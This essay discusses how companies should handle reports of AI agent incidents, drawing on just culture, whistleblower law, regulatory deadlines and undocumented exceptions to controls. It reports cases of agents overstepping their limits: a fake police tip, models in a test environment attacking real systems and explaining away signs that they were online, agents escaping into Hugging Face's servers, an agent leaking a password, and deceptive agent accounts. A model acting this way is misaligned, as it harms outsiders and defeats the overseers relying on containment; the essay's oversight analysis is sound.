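According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. These help them tell whether the cause was a fault in the system, something in the agent's surroundings (such as a prompt injection) or an error by the agent (such as misunderstanding a request). A busy engineer can't be expected to collect all that, so the reporting software should attach it to the report automatically. Session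 records often contain passwords and customer data, so the software should also remove as much of this as it can and limit who may open what remains.

The engineer should keep the session open and avoid trying to reproduce the suspicious action. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for the log, because many of METR's cases involved deception. If a tool may have read a password, someone should change it without waiting for the investigation to finish.

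Someone then has to answer quickly. Suppose an engineer reports that a calendar connector has asked to read their home folder. A useful reply, in this invented case, might arrive 15 minutes later:

> Thank you for stopping the session and noting the version number. The supplier added attachments on Tuesday, and the new request is part of that feature, so we think it's harmless. But nobody here had reviewed the new version, so we have paused it for everyone until we've done that. You can keep using the old version. Please report anything else that looks suspicious, even if you're less sure about it.

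The reply thanks the engineer for details they controlled, tells them what the team found and gives them a way to continue working. It also mentions that the false alarm showed the company that connectors could change without review. False alarms will often have some benefit that a reply can mention.

If the team has no answer within 15 minutes, it should acknowledge the report and say when it will send the next update. Otherwise, an engineer waiting for permission to restart an agent will restart it without permission. Night-time reports need the same attention, at least when the agent can reach customer data or live systems.

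A company can judge its reporting system by how long people take to report suspicious tool behaviour, how long they wait for a useful reply, and how many of them report again after a false alarm. The last measure is probably the most informative, since people who get a dismissive answer stop reporting. The number of reports is a bad target for the same reason quotas are.

Some people will be wrong every time they report, which needn't be a worry. In the phishing trial, 22% of the employees who reported anything never reported a real phishing email, and most of them had sent only one report. A company that restricts people after a single mistake would lose many reporters before learning whether their reports were usually accurate. If someone keeps sending reports with no detail, the company should talk to them briefly before restricting them.

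### 81 days in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was carrying out an automated test in which it invented and performed tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form there as though it might know something about a killing.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

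Anthropic was unaware of the tip for 72 of the 81 days of delay, so a faster procedure for notifying outsiders could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. The larger failure was that no person or monitor noticed a model submitting a form to the police, which would have been obvious to report if anyone had been watching the session.

The police didn't notice either. They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached the centre that vets tips. The spam filter prevented wasted police work, but it also blocked the most likely way Anthropic might have heard about the problem sooner. Organisations therefore can't rely on complaints from the people their agents disturb to learn about problems.

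Anthropic shut down the testing process, added a validation step for future tests and cut off Claude's internet access in all internal tests until it has confirmed that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It describes the real-world impact of this and the other incidents in its report as minimal. The police accepted that their safeguards had limited the effect, but still objected to an AI system posing as someone with knowledge of a homicide. An agent can harm a company's relations with outsiders even when it does little damage.

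### Legal deadlines for telling outsiders

False-positive reports normally stay inside the company. But once a check confirms a real incident, the company may be legally required to tell a regulator within hours or days. Most of these deadlines depend on the type of harm, not on whether an AI agent caused it.

| Rule | Who has to report, and what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data, after a breach likely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
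| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Organisations in important sectors, after a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, and a final report a month after that |
| EU financial resilience rules (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms, after a major incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| US securities rules | Listed companies, after a material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after deciding that it is material |
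| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced AI models, after a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models, after a critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed its safety chapter, after a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

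A bank whose engineers use a coding agent would be concerned mainly with the GDPR and DORA. If the agent sent customer records to a stranger's server, the bank might have to notify two authorities by different deadlines. The California and New York laws would apply to the company that developed the model.

The false murder tip probably falls outside all of these rules, since nobody was hurt and the police found no sign of a data breach. Anthropic gave notice nine days after discovery, which would have met a 15-day limit but not a 72-hour one.

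Several of the deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of an incident, so an unread report is a legal risk. European data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and expect it to investigate promptly when it first hears of a possible breach. If an engineer reports a leak on Friday evening and nobody opens the message until Monday, the bank could struggle to argue that the 72 hours started on Monday.

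## Blame, protection and the willingness to report mistakes

An engineer who reports a strange connector has usually done nothing wrong. Suppose instead that an engineer opens an agent's network access on release night and discovers two days later that the agent sent a customer's password to an unknown server. Someone should change that password at once, but the engineer can't explain the leak without admitting to opening the network access.

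In the earlier calculation, the engineer gained credit when a report turned out to be right, but here a correct report also gets the engineer into trouble. An engineer who cares only about credit and punishment will stay silent if the likely punishment outweighs the credit, even when certain that the leak is real. Fear of being found out later is a reason to report, but a weak one if the only record is a log on the engineer's own laptop.

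### Error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness

Just culture, one of the four parts of James Reason's account of safety culture, protects people who report honest mistakes but not those who act recklessly. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, brought the idea into hospitals. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx separates three kinds of behaviour:

- Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing.
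- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that people have convinced themselves is the right way to get the job done.
- Reckless behaviour is a choice to put others in harm's way, like driving drunk.

Marx wants managers to respond to errors by improving the system, to at-risk behaviour by coaching people and removing their reasons for taking shortcuts, and to recklessness with punishment.

A no-blame policy would protect all three. Reason, in a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), calls such a policy an improvement on punishing everyone, but objects that it ignores people who wilfully and often repeatedly do dangerous things, and offers no way to tell them apart from everyone else. He reports that aviation organisations which had tried to separate culpable acts from blameless ones judged only around 10% of the actions behind bad events to be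 culpable. That figure is an impression from a few organisations, and it depends on where each set the threshold. If it is roughly right, a company can promise protection for most mistakes without promising it for all.

### Three engineers who opened the network

In an invented case, Ruth, Owen and Karl work for the same company, and each of them leaves an agent with unrestricted network access.

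Ruth meant to add one address to the approved list but mistyped the entry, which let every address through. Reason's substitution test is whether an equally competent colleague could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. One clearly could have, so punishing Ruth would achieve nothing. The company should find out why a typing mistake can let every address through.

Owen opened the network on purpose before a release. Everyone on his team does this, and the team lead showed him how. He passes the substitution test too, but the test has a weakness because it measures how ordinary an act is, and a whole team can be doing something dangerous. This is at-risk behaviour, and coaching Owen alone would be unfair and probably useless. The company also needs to coach the lead and fix whatever makes the approved route too slow before a release.

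Karl did the same thing last month. A security colleague then explained that his agent could read customer passwords, asked him to keep the network closed, and showed him how to get an address approved in 20 minutes. This week he opened it again to avoid the approval call. He knew the risk was serious and had a workable alternative, so discipline is reasonable.

Karl's case depends on more than the warning. If he had called and nobody had answered, or if his manager had told him to open the network anyway, his case would have been much closer to Owen's. An investigator who follows Reason's decision tree checks whether the procedure was workable before treating a deliberate violation as reckless. Marx also accepts that breaking a rule is sometimes right.

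Suppose Ruth's mistake leaks a password and what Karl did causes no harm. A company that punishes people based on outcomes would discipline Ruth and might never speak to Karl. *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001) describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses points for medication errors and could dismiss anyone who passed 55. An error that did no harm added 5 points for its outcome, while one that killed a patient added 70. A nurse who made a harmless error while drunk could therefore have kept their job, while a conscientious nurse whose error killed a patient could have lost theirs.

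Someone has to decide which case is which. EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture Guidance Material* (2022) treats as central the questions of who decides and what part experts in the work play. Karl's manager is a poor choice if they also set the deadline. The Global Aviation Information Network suggests a group drawn from safety, operations, management and human resources. For agent controls, the group also needs an engineer who uses the tools, because an outsider may not realise how easy Ruth's slip was to make.

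The group has to apply the same standard to everyone. Hospital staff surveyed by Marx's firm held doctors and nurses to very different standards for the same lapse in hand hygiene. A software company will be similarly tempted to judge Karl by a different standard if he is its best engineer. It is also easier to adopt the "just culture" label than to change the practice. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* describes healthcare organisations that were quick to claim they had a just culture when direct observation contradicted them.

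### Better-led teams, more recorded errors

In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, found that hospital units with better leaders recorded more drug errors, though she had expected them to make fewer. Psych Safety summarises the study in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

Investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals, using patient charts, visits and confidential reports. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. Separately, staff rated their managers and teams. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74.

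Edmondson favoured the explanation that good managers' staff hide fewer errors, rather than that good managers somehow cause them. For errors that came to light only because someone volunteered them, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that investigators also found in the charts, which staff could less easily hide, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With only eight units, chance could account for the gap between the two correlations. But a second researcher, who hadn't seen the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the rates with one exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

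Edmondson couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed, so the study doesn't show whether the open units were safer. A later survey of 256 emergency nurses in Iran, *The impact of patient safety culture and the leader coaching behaviour*, also linked coaching to willingness to report, but it measured only what nurses said they intended to do. Nobody has published a similar study of engineers who use AI agents. If the pattern carries over, a manager should be slow to conclude that a team is more careless than another because it admits to far more agent mistakes.

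### What US pilots get for reporting themselves

Pilots have a good reason not to tell the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about their mistakes, because it can fine them or suspend their licences. Since the 1970s they have been able to tell NASA instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how this works. NASA removes the names from each report and returns the identifying strip to the pilot as a receipt. The FAA can't use a report to take action against anyone unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

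The FAA might still learn of the violation some other way, for example from a radar recording. In that case it can record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
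- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Under equivalent rules, Ruth would escape a penalty, but Karl wouldn't, and nor would Owen, because he opened the network deliberately. Leaving Owen unprotected is a serious gap for a company that wants to know about shortcuts. Marx cites a US airline that traced more than half of its maintenance mishaps to knowing violations of company policy, mostly habits that had developed among staff who didn't realise how much risk they added. Owen is the person who can tell the company about such a habit, so a company copying the FAA's conditions should also protect people who disclose a team shortcut before anyone has warned them about it.

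Most companies can't ask NASA to collect their reports, but they can send the reports to people with no power to discipline anyone and keep reporters' names from line managers. Karl's manager could then learn of a problem from the security team without learning who reported it.

### Denmark's 2001 law

Danish aviation incident reports lost their protection in 1997, when a freedom of information ruling forced the regulator to reveal what was in them. According to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. The protection was later restored.

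Denmark's parliament changed the law on flight safety reporting in 2001. Under the new rules, described in SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), air traffic controllers and pilots must report safety events, and failing to do so is an offence. They can't be punished for an event they report within 72 hours, unless it involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is also an offence. Employers can still retrain a controller or take them off certain duties, but only to restore competence.

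In the law's first year, reports to Denmark's air traffic service rose from about 15 to 980. This overstates the law's effect, because many of the 980 concerned small deviations and technical faults. Reports of aircraft coming too close together are a fairer comparison, and the Global Aviation Information Network says these rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. This roughly threefold rise is more likely to reflect greater willingness to report than a sudden decline in controllers' performance. Reports from flight crews also rose, by over 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

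The law made reporting compulsory, confidential and safe from punishment all at once, and the air traffic service also hired investigators who answered every report. So nobody can say how much of the rise came from immunity alone. The fall in 1998 suggests that exposure matters even without a new penalty. Similarly, Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 incident at Schiphol airport. The court didn't punish them, but Moxon reported for FlightGlobal that incident reports fell by 50%.

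Denmark also has some evidence of safer flying, which more reports alone don't guarantee. The reports showed that light aircraft were straying onto runways, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout, and the regulator began a campaign about it in autumn 2002. Recorded cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year over the period, so a general loss of interest in reporting probably doesn't explain the fall.

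### What a blameless review still has to record

Software teams have their own form of protection, the blameless review (or blameless post-mortem). The people involved in an outage reconstruct what happened, and the company promises not to punish them for an honest account. John Allspaw, then a senior engineering manager at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised the practice in a 2012 essay that explicitly linked it to just culture. Google's engineers described a similar process in their 2016 book on running large services.

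The word "blameless" can tempt people to leave out what anyone did. A review is useful only if it records the decisions and why they made sense at the time. For the leak that followed release night, an invented record might read:

> At 11.20 pm an engineer on the release team opened the agent's network access so it could download a package. The engineer thought the project needed the package and had called the approval number twice without an answer. The system let one person change this setting. The session gave the agent a customer password that the task didn't need, and at 11.34 the agent sent it to an address outside the approved list. We don't yet know whether the package or a web page caused this. The engineer found the transfer in the session log on Saturday and reported it, and the security team changed the password 11 minutes later. The platform lead will remove customer passwords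 from these sessions by 12 June. The security manager will arrange night cover for approvals by 19 June.

The record identifies the engineer by role, which is enough for a reader to learn from it. Reducing it to "network access was changed outside the agreed process" would protect the engineer's feelings but hide both unanswered calls and the agent's part. The team should keep the session record with the review, because a fix aimed only at the engineer won't stop a hostile package.

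Sometimes a review will find conduct that may call for discipline. The person running the review should then refer that question to the group that decides on discipline and continue the technical work. Everyone taking part needs to know before they speak that their protection has this limit. Staff who were promised complete immunity and then saw a colleague lose their job would be right to say less in the next review.

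### Does protection make people careless?

Punishment is supposed to prevent mistakes as well as respond to them. Marx quotes the argument, from the American Law Institute's commentary on its model criminal code, that people have an additional motive to take care when they know they can be punished for carelessness. Ruth might have checked her entry twice if a mistake could have cost her a bonus. If reporting protected people from punishment, an engineer could also open the network whenever it was convenient and report it afterwards.

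But how well a punishment deters people depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the penalty. Suppose a company hears about 40 of every 100 loosened controls, mostly from the engineers responsible, and fines the engineer $100 each time. The average fine per loosened control is then $40. If the company doubles the fine and engineers stop confessing, so that it hears about only 15, the average falls to $30. The larger fine is then a weaker deterrent, and the company no longer hears about 25 loosened controls that it would have known about before.

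The figures are invented. The argument is also weaker where detection doesn't depend on confessions. A company that copies every settings change to a separate log will catch Karl whether or not he confesses, and can punish him without losing much information. But the log won't record what Ruth thought she had typed, or why Owen's team opens the network before every release. Good logging makes it easier to be strict about deliberate acts, but the company still depends just as much on people's explanations. The insurance problem is easier to solve, since the FAA's conditions already exclude deliberate violations and recent offenders.

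The objection is strongest in Owen's case. He made a choice, so a penalty might have changed it, and Marx concedes that discipline can deter people who knowingly disregard a risk. Coaching people the first time and disciplining them if they repeat the act after a clear warning seems a sensible compromise, but no trial has compared it with stricter or more lenient policies. Marx also says, without giving figures, that aviation and industrial safety programmes greatly reduced harm by letting people report their errors. There is much better evidence that protection increases reporting than that it reduces accidents.

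### "User error" at Amazon

When the Financial Times attributed an outage at Amazon's cloud business to AI, Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". In the same statement, it described its long-standing Correction of Error process, in which staff review incidents to learn from them, regardless of how much they affected customers. It also announced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

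Just-culture principles would support the safeguards, because they change the conditions in which one person's mistake can cause an outage. Calling the outage "user error" instead treats a person as the cause, when the same facts would support saying that a role had too much access and that nobody had to check it.

Amazon was arguing with a newspaper about whether AI was at fault, and may not have meant to criticise an employee. It didn't name anyone or mention disciplinary action. But its engineers can read the statement too, and someone deciding whether to report their own misconfigured agent might remember the phrase better than the review process. A company can deny that a model malfunctioned without blaming the user, for example by saying which permission was too broad and what it has changed.

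### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which the company's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say publicly what the researchers had shared or with whom.

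The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that they had followed the working norms of the time and that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also said they weren't the source of a leak to the press.

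The public evidence can't settle who is right, and the two accounts may overlap. A written policy can be clear even when everyone in a team works differently, as Owen's team does. The questions that separated Owen's case from Karl's apply here too: would a colleague in the same job have sent the same messages, and had anyone warned the three to stop? If they were following normal practice, a just culture would have called for a clear correction before any dismissal. If they had ignored a specific warning about sensitive material, dismissal would be easier to defend.

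The effect on other staff doesn't depend on the answer. The three wrote that if normal conduct could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". An employer often can't publish the details of a dismissal, especially one that concerns confidential information, but it can tell staff what kinds of material they may send to an outside evaluator and who can approve doubtful cases. On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers at the company.

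### Whistleblower protection in California and the EU

An employer can promise a just culture and then break that promise. Whistleblower laws restrict what the employer may do to someone who reports wrongdoing, whether or not it has made one.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of developers of the most advanced AI models, if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in the public and private sectors, including contractors, former staff and job applicants |
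| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's AI safety rules | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, which include data protection, network security and the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |
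| What the employer must set up | At large developers, an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates for the person who reported | At companies with 50 or more workers, a confidential channel that acknowledges reports within 7 days and gives feedback within 3 months |

SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A leaked customer password falls far below this threshold. The law also doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the people an employee can tell, so it probably wouldn't protect messages to them. It doesn't protect an engineer at a bank that merely uses a coding agent, although California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report other legal violations.

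The EU directive would protect the bank's engineer in many more situations. If the bank hid a leak of personal data from the regulator, the engineer could report that to a public authority without telling the bank first.

### Why the two kinds of report need separate channels

Suppose an engineer tells a manager that an agent has leaked customer records, and the manager replies, "Delete the log and don't mention it." The engineer should report the leak to the security team within minutes, using the same button as for any other odd behaviour. Reporting the instruction to delete the log means making an allegation against the manager, so that report should go to someone the manager can't influence.

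A single channel would handle either reports of suspicious tool behaviour or allegations of misconduct badly. If every report went to lawyers under whistleblowing rules, an engineer reporting a slightly suspicious connector would face a formal process and might wait weeks for a reply. If every report went to the security queue, the manager or a close colleague might read an allegation of misconduct. The security team needs to share technical details widely so that other teams can check their own agents, whereas a misconduct investigator has to limit who knows about the case.

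The protections differ as well. An engineer who opened the network needs to know that the company won't punish an honest mistake. A whistleblower needs protection from retaliation for exposing someone else's conduct, and whistleblower laws don't generally excuse the reporter's own part in that conduct. If the engineer who reports the manager also caused the leak, they may need both.

Engineers won't always know which reporting channel to use, so the security team should accept every report, deal with the technical danger and explain how to take an allegation further. It should not pass on the reporter's name unless the reporter agrees. The reporting page should list the outside authorities that staff can contact directly, since an engineer who suspects a cover-up is unlikely to ask a manager for their contact details.

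## Exceptions, workarounds and why undocumented ones weaken protection

Owen opened his agent's network access because everyone on his team does, and he may never think the habit worth mentioning. Until someone mentions it, the security team will rely on a network limit that doesn't exist on his team's machines. People depart from controls for good and bad reasons, and an organisation can tolerate many departures if it knows about them, but undocumented ones cause most of the trouble.

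### Five departures from a control

On release night, when the network limit blocks the download at 11.20, several different things could happen next:

- An exception is a departure that someone with the authority to do so has granted. The security engineer on duty approves the server for one night and records the decision.
- An undocumented exception has no recorded reason, owner or end date. The security engineer says "fine, go ahead" on the phone, and nobody writes it down.
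- A workaround leaves the control formally on but defeats its purpose. The engineer gets the unchecked package onto the machine by another route.
- A bypass switches the control off or avoids it altogether. The engineer opens the network.
- A misconfiguration is a setting that differs from what people intended. The limit never blocks the download, because a typing mistake like Ruth's has already let every address through.

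One event can fit two of these descriptions. Owen's bypass is also an undocumented exception, because nobody recorded why his team opens the network, who is responsible for this or when it should stop. The distinctions matter mainly because different departures are found in different ways. A scan of settings can reveal a bypass or a misconfiguration but will miss a workaround, because a workaround leaves the setting as it should be.

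### A sealed test that was online

The break-ins that Anthropic found when it reviewed its security tests in July 2026 are harder to classify. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose test environments Anthropic was using.

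In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. In a third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then identified the target as real and stopped.

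The open internet connection is best described as a misconfiguration. Nobody had granted internet access, so it wasn't an exception, and the models didn't have to defeat a control because the connection was already open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* was corrected to make clear that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape". But Anthropic says only that neither company knew about the open connection, and doesn't explain the misunderstanding. If someone had once opened the connection for a good reason and never documented it, the result would have looked the same.

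Anthropic also made a deliberate exception for the tests by removing the safeguards that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It says those safeguards would have stopped the behaviour, and that running without them is safe only if the test is properly contained. The sealed environment therefore had to replace the missing safeguards, and the misconfiguration removed that protection without anyone noticing. The fourth incident that Anthropic found dates from January, so environments from the same partner had been online, at least some of the time, for about six months.

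Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In August, it added that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly. It admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

An exception record wouldn't have revealed the open connection in Irregular's environments, since nobody records a departure they don't know about. Someone had to test whether the environment was sealed. Anthropic now asks its partners to run this test before every evaluation. It also asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. When Anthropic searched its own recent evaluations, it found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in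 elsewhere.

### How many users have standing exceptions

Deliberate departures are much more common. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing allow rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Five per cent had allowed every command, and another 43% had let a general-purpose programming language run freely, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, about 97% of the people with a rule had one with almost no limits. If they are shares of the people with rules, about half did.

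Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run the agent in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

These figures don't measure wrongdoing, since the 62% includes people who once stopped the prompts for a harmless command. Some of the sessions in bypass mode may have run inside an isolated environment, as Anthropic advises, and some employers may have approved them. But an allow rule of this kind specifies only a command, so even a carefully considered rule is an undocumented exception unless someone keeps a note elsewhere.

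The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A saved rule stays until someone deletes it, so the share can keep rising even if people write rules no more often than before. The growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users were rapidly becoming less cautious.

The figures predate August, when Anthropic began making its automated action check the default. While the check is running, it sets aside the broadest allow rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Switching to manual approval, which Anthropic recommends for high-stakes work, can therefore reduce protection. Suppose an engineer saved a broad rule on a rushed afternoon in May, and in December she switches to manual approval before changing a live database. Any command the May rule covers will then run with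 neither a prompt nor the automated check.

### What goes wrong without a record

The engineer in that example had forgotten her own rule. It's worse when the person who made an exception has left, because nobody can remove an exception they don't know about. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) reports on interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company about how they dealt with its security rules. Nineteen were worried about how the company managed access. One said five or six people who had left or moved to other parts of the business still had a password.

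An exception that nobody removes will outlive its reason. The release goes out on Friday and the network stays open, because nothing prompts anyone to decide again. Suppose a company's engineers make four exceptions a week and need each one for two weeks. If every exception expires on time, the number live at any moment is:

4 × 2 = 8

If none expires, the number live after a year is:

4 × 52 = 208

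Of those 208 exceptions, 200 no longer have a reason. Even if people remember to remove half of the exceptions after two weeks, 108 are still live at the end of the year, and 100 of them are out of date. At ten minutes each, reviewing 8 exceptions takes 80 minutes, but reviewing 208 would take almost 35 hours, so the review probably won't happen.

Clearing a backlog can also stop other work. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly because problems had built up in messy code. It flagged over 10% of the environments for faults and required every repaired one to pass a new review before returning to use. These were faults rather than exceptions, but they had accumulated in a similar way.

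People copy the workarounds they see. A new engineer who finds the network open on a colleague's machine can't tell whether the security team approved it, and will reasonably assume that it did. One employee interviewed by Kirlappos and colleagues described a way of receiving blocked documents as "the first trick that was taught to me". Something similar happens in hospitals. A participant in the interview study *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* described a clinician from elsewhere who found it odd how loosely the hospital handled requests for blood, but said that after a while you just accept it.

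Undocumented exceptions also make risk estimates false. Suppose a company has two independent checks on its agents, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. Together they should miss:

10% × 10% = 1%

Now suppose that one check is off in a quarter of sessions and the company doesn't know. In those sessions, the remaining check misses 10% by itself. The overall rate, if dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, is:

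0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 10% = 3.25%

The true risk is 3.25%, more than three times the 1% estimate. A manager who relied on the estimate when giving agents access to customer records might have decided differently with the true figure. About three quarters of the missed actions come from the quarter of sessions with one check turned off, so a company that knew which sessions those were could focus on them.

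The quarter matches Anthropic's June figure for sessions that began in bypass mode, but the 10% miss rates are invented. The calculation also makes two generous assumptions, that dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions and that the checks fail independently. People probably switch checks off most often for urgent or unusual work, which may be more dangerous than average. If half of the dangerous actions happened in that quarter of sessions, the combined miss rate would be 5.5%. Checks also tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people did worse than usual on the commands that the automated check had missed.

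### The waivers before Challenger

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how engineers and managers at NASA came to accept a danger they had known about for years. She called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from a standard comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, known as O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. NASA had originally expected no damage to the O-rings, but engineers had seen erosion on 14 of the previous 24 missions, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). The engineers analysed the damage and concluded that a certain amount was safe, and NASA kept flying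 the shuttle.

Then a flight in April 1985 came back with an O-ring that had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum engineers had calculated, 0.090 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until NASA had resolved the problem or had good grounds to think it wouldn't recur. He then waived the constraint for every later flight. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that senior managers didn't know about the constraint or the six consecutive waivers. Five days before Challenger's last launch, staff wrongly marked the problem as closed in the tracking system, so the constraint didn't come up in the final reviews and Challenger flew, in the commission's words, "without any record of a waiver".

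One of the commissioners, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next attempt look safer. Vaughan disagreed. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and successful missions had convinced people that flying was safe. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains how competent people who believed they had followed all the rules could become convinced of this. Warning signs were ambiguous, since a flight with damage would often be followed by one with less. NASA grounded the shuttle for obvious dangers, but its budget and schedule did not allow a full study of doubtful ones. Reviewers at four levels also depended on the project team's own analysis, so they approved its conclusions when they should have challenged them.

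Challenger suggests that keeping records of exceptions is not enough. The manager who granted the waivers had the authority to do so, but he had also imposed the constraint he was waiving, nobody above him saw the waivers, and they could continue indefinitely. If an engineer's team lead renews an exception for open network access every two weeks because nothing has gone wrong, the company will have complete records and the same problem. Someone outside the team needs to decide on renewals, and "it was fine last time" shouldn't count as a reason.

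NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem only months before. Sedlar and colleagues describe research which found that staff reported fewer and fewer anomalies before each accident, probably because they no longer regarded them as anomalies. A company whose engineers report fewer exceptions each month should consider whether they have likewise stopped regarding them as exceptions before it treats the decline as an improvement.

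### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, developed a related idea while studying a 1994 accident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. He called it practical drift, and the workplace safety trade magazine ISHN quotes his definition: the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures".

NASA changed its official view of how much damage was acceptable. In practical drift, the written rule stays the same but people gradually stop following it, often because their own way works better locally. This causes problems when another group relies on the written rule. Owen's team is a good example. Its open network might do no harm for a year, until the database team, which has read the policy and believes the network is closed, gives the agents a customer password. Each team's decision makes sense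 given what it knows, but together the decisions create a leak.

### Is AI normalising deviance?

In December 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He argues that companies increasingly let unreliable model output trigger real actions because it usually goes well, and then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. He describes "temporary" shortcuts that become the new baseline, until people forget why the guardrails existed. Willison (2025), in a piece with the same title, shares the concern and wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes a loss that makes headlines.

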